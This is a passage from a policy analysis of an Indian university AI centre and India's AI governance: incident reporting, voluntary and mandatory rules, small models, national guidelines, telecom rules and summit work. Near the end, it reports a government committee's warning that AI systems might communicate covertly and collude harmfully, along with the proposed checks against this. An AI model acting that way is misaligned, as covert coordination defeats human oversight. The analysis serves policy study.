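An editor would remove the names of the widow and the department, and a managing editor would approve the entry for publication. The team would acknowledge her report within "N" days and send a note to the department and its regulator. In sectors without a regulator, the relevant government department would take part instead, which for a state pension could be the same department that stopped her payments.

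The department would then have "M" days to post an alert on its own website and "M+K" days to explain what it had done. The alert would largely undo the department's anonymity, since anyone could match it to the database entry. Raju and Ravindran leave the deadlines open but suggest borrowing from existing law, such as the 72-hour limit they cite for reporting breaches of personal data. The closest real case they discuss is nH Predict, an American algorithm that led to insurers refusing elderly people's claims. They say such a case needs a rapid, mandatory response, such as restricting the algorithm and reimbursing people. In the widow's case, that would mean stopping the automatic cut-offs and repaying her.

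Finally, the team would review the response and close the case on terms agreed with the regulator. The department could fix its software and still owe the widow several months of pension, so she might also need the two-tier complaints process. She would complain to the department first and could then ask for an independent national review. Raju and Ravindran set no time limit for the department's answer, a serious omission when the person waiting has no other income.

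### Voluntary commitments and mandatory reporting

Mohanty wants companies to make voluntary commitments, while Raju and Ravindran want many of them to be legally required to report incidents and to face possible penalties. However, Ravindran, who co-wrote the incident paper, also gave Mohanty feedback on a draft of his. At the conclave where the centre launched the incident framework, Ravindran called for a "multi-pronged governance approach" that included voluntary commitments.

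Risk tiers would remove much of the conflict. In the detailed description of the reporting process, reporting is mandatory only for high-risk and "unacceptable" systems, and companies with other systems may report if they wish. Many of Mohanty's industry contacts favoured a similar arrangement, with voluntary rules for most uses and extra rules for the riskiest.

But Raju and Ravindran go beyond their reporting process, recommending mandatory reporting by organisations that use AI in their daily work and a law requiring all AI providers to disclose risks and incidents. Because they define an incident broadly, these rules could require a small shop to report every mistake its chatbot makes. The narrower version is more practical, and the centre should make clear which one it supports.

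Neither paper sets out which uses belong in which tier. The process could be circular, because mandatory reporting needs a list of high-risk uses, but Mohanty wants to base that list partly on incident reports. Starting with voluntary reports and news stories would provide some data, but mostly about careful companies and the failures that journalists noticed. It would be better for the government to start with a short provisional list of uses where mistakes can clearly do serious harm, such as welfare, policing and medical diagnosis, and revise it as reports come in.

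Even with agreed tiers, the papers would differ on high-risk systems. Some of Mohanty's interviewees wanted to try voluntary rules for these systems first, and he concludes that opinion leans towards testing such rules on safer uses, then gradually extending them to high-risk ones. Voluntary rules are compatible with compulsory reporting if the law separates how a company builds its system from what it must disclose when the system fails. A hospital could follow a voluntary standard for testing its diagnostic software and still have a legal duty to report a missed cancer. Those reports would also show whether the voluntary standard was working, which the government would need to know before replacing it. Fines and shutdowns are harder to reconcile with Mohanty's approach because they fall outside his definition of self-regulation.

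### Frugal AI

The most recent of the four papers, *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (November 2026), proposes that India rely less on large, expensive models and develop smaller, specialised ones that work in several languages, according to Deccan Chronicle. The aim is to get the most public value from the least computing power, energy and money. This fits with Ravindran's earlier argument in *AI models for India* that Indian companies had an opportunity to build models for particular fields and for Indian languages.

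The economic argument for small models is fairly strong. *Why AI is thinking small*, in IIT Madras's own magazine Shaastra, points out that a sales chatbot doesn't need a model trained on all of human knowledge. It defines small language models as those with fewer than 40 billion parameters. Vincent Belinga, a senior economist at the World Bank, also thinks India should focus on spreading existing AI applications and invest only selectively in the most advanced models, according to webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026). These are informed opinions, but they don't show that a small model would do a particular public job well enough.

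A cheaper model may be less capable, and its mistakes may cost more than it saves. If it misreads a pension application, the claimant bears much of that cost. Tests from IIT Madras give mixed evidence on specialised models. Sarvam's system did best overall in the first Voice of India results, but in LExT the medical models often scored below general ones.

There is less evidence on safety. In IndiCASA, the two smallest models had lower overall bias scores than larger ones from the same developers, but missing answers make that comparison unreliable, and none of the seven models tested was large. A small model with a narrow task is easier to test thoroughly, and an organisation can run it on its own computers without sending people's data elsewhere. But a department that chooses a small model to save money may also cut back on testing and human review.

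Frugal AI may not be Indian either. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan recount in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that Sarvam, which has had preferential access to computer chips through government support, announced that it would run open-weight models, including several from China, for customers. A government department might therefore find that the cheapest adequate model is foreign. To choose well, the department would need to compare small and large models on the same real tasks, in each language its users speak, and count the cost of checking and correcting mistakes as well as the cost of running the model.

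## Advice to governments and what came of it

Ravindran sat on both committees that drafted India's national AI guidelines. He served as an individual expert, and the official member list describes him as a professor at IIT Madras without mentioning the centre. The centre had a smaller role. The second committee cited two CeRAI papers, and the centre hosted two conclaves before the India AI Impact Summit.

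### The subcommittee and its draft

MeitY formed a subcommittee on AI governance on 9 November 2023, according to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group. The subcommittee worked under an advisory group led by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. Hindustan Times (2025) and USISPF (2025), a US-India business forum, reported that Ravindran headed the subcommittee. The government's later account lists him only as a member, along with Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT.

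MeitY published the subcommittee's draft report in early January 2025. Its main proposal was a "whole-of-government" approach, with a permanent Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee to bring ministries and regulators together, as Storyboard18 reported. The subcommittee wanted to test existing laws in fields such as health and banking before writing new ones. But it warned that high risks could also arise outside tightly regulated fields, and suggested considering a basic framework for all AI.

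It also favoured a "techno-legal" approach, which builds legal requirements into the technology. One idea was to give everyone in an AI supply chain a permanent digital identity, so that investigators could trace who was responsible when something went wrong.

The consultation was due to close on 27 January but ran until 27 February, according to IndiaAI. The government later counted more than 2,500 submissions. Abhishek Singh, by then head of the IndiaAI Mission, spoke of "over 650 inputs", according to BOOM's *MeitY Unveils India's AI Governance Guidelines*. The two figures may count different things.

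Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the draft. The Internet Governance Project (2025) argued that "AI" is advanced machine learning, which people have used for 30 years, and that many worries about it apply to digital technology in general. On that view, there is less reason to write special rules for AI.

*Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'*, by Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues, called for more specific rules. Without risk tiers, they argued, the same requirements could be too lenient for biometric surveillance and too strict for a chatbot. They also objected to putting the proposed technical secretariat under MeitY, because the secretariat might favour the government's own projects or those of large technology companies. They suggested an oversight body with members from universities, industry and civil society. They doubted the digital identity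 scheme because the subcommittee had modelled it on electronic consent records, which were not designed for that purpose.

### The final Guidelines

In July 2025 MeitY appointed a second committee, chaired by Ravindran, to review the comments and write the final version. Ghosh and Sharma were also members, so at least three people who had worked on the draft helped judge the criticism of it. No digital rights group was represented on the committee. Amlan Mohanty, a member who wrote the centre's self-regulation paper, is listed only as a fellow at NITI Aayog. Kalika Bali is listed as an adviser to IndiaAI, while the government's press release, Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), instead gives her job at Microsoft Research India.

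MeitY unveiled the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025) on 5 November 2025. They have seven principles, or *sutras*:

- **Trust is the foundation:** people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it.
- **People first:** humans should have final control over AI systems as far as possible.
- **Innovation over restraint:** "all other things being equal", responsible innovation should come before caution.
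- **Fairness and equity:** developers should test systems for discrimination, especially against marginalised groups.
- **Accountability:** responsibility should depend on what each company does, the risk of harm and the care it takes.
- **Understandable by design:** users and regulators should get explanations they can follow, where technically feasible.
- **Safety, resilience and sustainability:** systems should be robust and use resources efficiently, and developers should be encouraged to build smaller models.

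The committee adapted all seven from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, and did not name the centre's own papers as the source.

The committee concluded that India does not need a separate AI law "at this stage", because existing laws cover many of the risks. Someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person, for example, can be prosecuted under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. The committee did find gaps. India bans tests to determine the sex of a foetus because some parents abort girls, and the committee wanted the government to check whether that law covers AI models that read medical scans. It also wanted to amend the Information Technology Act, which dates from 2000 and does not make clear who is liable for what an AI system generates.

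The Guidelines give the main jobs to three bodies:

- An **AI Governance Group** of ministries and regulators, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, would coordinate policy.
- A **Technology and Policy Expert Committee**, appointed by MeitY, would advise it.
- The **AI Safety Institute**, which the government had recently set up, would test systems, draft standards and advise regulators.

These plans only partly meet the objections Dadhich and colleagues had raised. The committee recommended a risk classification system but did not write one. The governance group would consist of officials and regulators, and the expertise listed for the advisory committee covers technology, law, public administration and national security but not civil society.

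In February 2026, the explainer *India AI Governance Guidelines*, from the government's Press Information Bureau, still listed the governance group and the expert committee as recommendations. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* described efforts to establish the group and the safety institute as "ongoing". The centre's website has a page headed *AISI (AI Safety Institute)*, but the heading alone does not establish that the centre has a formal role in the institute.

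### The dispute over enforcement

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights group, made the main objection to the draft. IFF (2025) wrote that self-regulation and ethical principles are a helpful start but "simply not enough" to protect people's rights without enforceable legal standards. A critic in Tech Policy Press praised many of the draft's recommendations but feared that relying on voluntary commitments would weaken them.

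The second committee accepted part of this criticism. It acknowledged that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and proposed other kinds of pressure, such as transparency reports, outside audits, monitoring by competitors and parliamentary hearings. Most of these work by threatening a company's reputation, so they are weakest where harm is hard to see. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects loan applicants from one caste more often than equally qualified applicants from another. A rejected applicant sees only her own result, so she can't detect the pattern, and neither can the bank's competitors. Even if she could, she couldn't sue the bank for breaking a voluntary code.

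The government answers that voluntary measures add to binding law and don't replace it. The committee wanted regulators to enforce existing laws promptly, and expected some voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matures. High-risk uses in fields such as health and finance might need extra safeguards. According to ANI, Jitin Prasada, a minister of state at MeitY, said the Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems. Waiting could also let regulators learn from voluntary reports which harms are common before they write rules that are difficult to change.

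This answer is convincing where the law is already clear, as with deepfake impersonation, but weaker where the committee found the law unclear, as with liability for AI-generated content. Prasada's assurance is also too strong, because the guidelines are non-binding and only a regulator with legal powers can stop a company from deploying a system. A new AI act would not automatically help the loan applicant, though. She would need someone with the power to inspect the bank's system, and the government could give the central bank that power without a general AI law.

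### Incident reporting

The idea of an Indian AI incident database is older than the centre. NITI Aayog made a similar recommendation in 2021, according to Hindustan Times. The subcommittee proposed a database in its January 2025 draft.

The Reserve Bank committee's report included a sample *AI Incident Reporting Form*. A bank officer would record when the incident happened and when someone detected it, the model and any outside vendor involved, the suspected cause, the immediate response, and whether the impact was low, moderate or high. The form has no separate box for the number of customers affected or for compensation, so it would be more useful for finding faults than for helping the people they harmed.

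The link between the centre and the final Guidelines is much clearer. Their passage on incident reporting cites the framework by Raju and Ravindran, which the centre had not yet published. Both documents propose a national database that can search smaller ones. But Ravindran chaired the committee, so the citation is weaker evidence of the centre's influence than if officials had found the paper on their own. The two documents also define an AI incident almost identically, but the definition comes from the OECD, so the similarity is little evidence that either document influenced the other.

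The committee left out the toughest parts of the framework, which were compulsory reporting for high-risk systems and possible fines. The Guidelines instead propose a database that encourages reports "without the threat of penalties". Companies may well be more open if they don't expect punishment, but those with something to hide can choose not to report.

Work on telecoms may have developed separately. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, drafted a standard for recording and classifying entries in a telecoms AI incident database. It could have drawn on expertise within the government, since Avinash Agarwal, a telecoms official on Ravindran's committee, had already co-written a 2024 paper, also cited in the Guidelines, on standardising AI incident reports.

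In January 2026 the Principal Scientific Adviser published a white paper that again called for a national database, according to NewKerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026). Public TV reported that public bodies, companies, researchers and civil-society organisations would submit reports. That list leaves out members of the public, whom both the centre and the Guidelines had included. The white paper also backed voluntary commitments by industry.

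The strictest official proposal came from the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) on 30 October 2026. Its draft guidelines would require telecoms companies to adopt board-approved AI policies, classify their systems by risk and report serious incidents, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*. TRAI had not yet set deadlines for the reports. Companies would also be answerable for AI they buy from vendors, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). Otherwise, an operator could blame its supplier for a failure, leaving customers with nobody to hold responsible.

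TRAI's plan resembles the compulsory reporting that Raju and Ravindran proposed, but TRAI had other models to follow. For example, since 2022, CERT-In has required organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours.

### The seven principles after 2025

The seven principles are easier to trace. The Reserve Bank committee wrote them for finance, and Ravindran's committee adapted them for every sector. TRAI then drafted its own guidelines to ensure "consistent and responsible implementation" of the national guidelines in telecoms, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). Ravindran's committee therefore influenced TRAI's draft, even if nobody at TRAI read the centre's papers.

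The principles are too general to settle many cases by themselves. A regulator could hardly penalise a company for failing to treat trust as a foundation, but it could check whether the company had reported a network failure. TRAI accepted comments until 27 November 2026. How useful its guidelines are will depend on what the final version requires and how TRAI enforces it.

### The India AI Impact Summit

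The centre's industry conclave on responsible AI, already planned for 7 October 2025, became an official part of the preparations for the summit. CeRAI's *Conclave on AI Governance* (2025) lists three themes: safe and trusted AI, inclusion, and AI that adds to human skills without replacing people. The safety session covered voluntary commitments and incident reporting, the subjects of the centre's two policy papers.

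Ravindran also chaired the summit's Safe and Trusted AI Working Group, one of seven groups that prepared for the meeting. CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) lists Yoichi Iida as the group's co-chair from Japan. The director of IIT Madras thanked MeitY, the government's IT ministry, for appointing Ravindran. The centre's role was to host the group's conclave in Chennai on 10 and 11 December. An IndiaAI Mission official said there that the group's discussions would feed into the summit's Leaders' Declaration, according to IIT Madras (2025).

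The main proposal at the December conclave was an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of datasets, tests, tools and advice, mainly for developing countries. For example, a Kenyan health ministry testing a Swahili chatbot could start with another country's methods. It would still have to write many of its own questions, because a test built around caste would miss much of what matters in Kenya.

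The Commons was at an early stage. The agenda called for discussion of the "need and interest" in such a collection and described what it would "possibly" contain. The agenda left open who would pay for the Commons and who would check the material's quality. The organisers had invited some people with relevant experience, including Peter Mattson, president of MLCommons, which develops shared tests for AI systems.

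At the summit in February 2026, the centre ran a stall, and Ravindran moderated a conversation with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to DT Next. They discussed the limits of current AI systems, including their difficulty with continual learning and long-term planning. This was a prominent role for Ravindran and the centre, which Google helped to fund. But neither the stall nor the conversation shows that the centre's ideas changed what governments agreed.

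### Tamil Nadu

Tamil Nadu, where the centre is based, adopted its Safe and Ethical AI Policy in 2020. The centre had no part in writing it because it opened three years later. The clearest link between the two is the December conclave, which the state's industries minister, T.R.B. Rajaa, inaugurated. According to IIT Madras, he said that the government had already introduced an ethical AI policy but that it "needs more value to it". His remark gave the centre an opening to offer advice, but it does not show that the state had asked for any.

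### Present harms and calls to slow AI

Some people working on AI safety want much stronger action than India has proposed. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises a discussion in which speakers called for a pause or slowdown in the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. India's approach leaves little room for this, because the Guidelines aim to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and tell regulators to prioritise "real and present harm" and threats to life or livelihood.

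Ravindran's committee listed loss of control as one of six main categories of risk, and warned that AI systems might communicate covertly and work together in harmful ways. It proposed human review of important decisions, regular testing, audit trails and automatic "circuit breakers" for systems that act too fast for people to supervise. These measures could help a bank or a power company contain a faulty system, but they would do little about a dangerous model that a foreign company was still training.

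India has good reasons to concentrate on present harms. People can already miss out on a job or a loan because of a biased system, and Indian regulators have more power over the companies that use AI in India than over the American laboratories that build the most advanced models. India is also not alone in putting growth first. The Takshashila Institution concluded that every major power chose innovation over accountability in 2025.

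The weakness of this approach is that it relies on evidence of harm. An incident database can help a government correct a mistake that happens many times, but not one that is catastrophic the first time. India could keep its present rules for ordinary uses and still support international limits on the most powerful models. It would give up relatively little by doing so while companies elsewhere build most of them. The two sides already agree on incident reporting, since the speakers in the Digital Watch summary also wanted countries to coordinate their reporting systems.
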